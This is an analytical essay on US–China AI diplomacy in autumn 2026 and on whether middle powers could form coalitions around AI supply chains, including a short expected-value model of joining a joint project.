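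The US and Chinese governments talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

The US and Chinese accounts of the November talks only partly match. Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" without explaining what these would be, while China emphasised keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human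 control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

None of this means the two governments have divided the world between them. AEI's *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict's Future* (2026) dismisses the Shenzhen meeting as a distraction from great-power competition, which continues through proxy wars. The pressure on countries to choose between the two AI blocs also suggests that both still expect to compete.

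Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks a comprehensive deal may be too ambitious because the two countries don't yet agree on which AI risks are most serious. He still wants them to cooperate where they can, since a model that helped terrorists would be dangerous whether it came from San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Limited cooperation of this kind could help or harm middle powers. If it slowed the leader's growth, middle powers' support would stay valuable for longer. But an agreement to keep dangerous models away from terrorists might restrict the free release of powerful models. Middle powers would then lose their best substitute for American AI, even if nobody intended to weaken them.

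They would also have had little influence over the terms. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains that the rest of the world has little say in how AI companies build and test the technology or how governments regulate it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, tried to be heard in Shenzhen. He met Xi there on 17 November and the next day called for governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports that he proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents. Canada's account of his meeting with Xi mentions an agreement to strengthen cooperation, but no mechanism or timetable.

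### Are middle powers too dependent to combine?

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, the countries with the most reason to combine against an AI leader would also find it hardest to withstand retaliation.

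Liu (2026), a supporter of cooperation, had already answered doubts like his in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. She agrees that no middle power can supply all its own AI, but argues that the superpowers can't either, because the supply chain runs through so many countries. Germany and South Korea, for instance, purify about 69% of the silicon that China uses. She recommends small coalitions in which each member contributes something the others need. For example, French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies make different parts of optical components for AI chips.

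Her examples also show the limits of this approach. The optical coalition includes an American company, so Washington could disrupt it. She also describes how South Korea developed its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019, which reduced Japan's leverage. A coalition may therefore do better by credibly threatening to withhold supplies than by withholding them.

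Brookings accepts much of Rachman's diagnosis but draws the opposite conclusion, that growing dependence is a reason to start a joint effort before factories and hospitals are locked in to one supplier. The disagreement is partly about timing. Rachman's doubts are more convincing if middle powers are already so dependent that a superpower can punish any joint effort with little harm to itself. The US reaction to the Canada–EU alliance should provide some evidence of whether they are.

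In *What AI Summits Are For*, Leicht warns that countries betting on a world with several centres of AI power could be cut off from both the American and the Chinese systems if they realise too late that only two centres remain.

Suppose an independent project is worth 80 to a country if several centres survive and 20 if only two do, while aligning with the United States is worth 60 in the first case and 50 in the second. The country should join the project only if it thinks the chance that several centres survive is above 60%. If it could switch to the American side late and still get 40 instead of 20, the chance would only need to be above about 33%.

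The terms for leaving may therefore matter as much as the project's chance of success. Brookings would let members keep their partnerships with American and Chinese companies, as long as they did not divert shared assets or weaken the coalition's security. This would make joining less risky, but it would also make it easier for Washington to win members back one at a time. Brookings therefore wants binding orders from governments and would share computing only with members that keep contributing.
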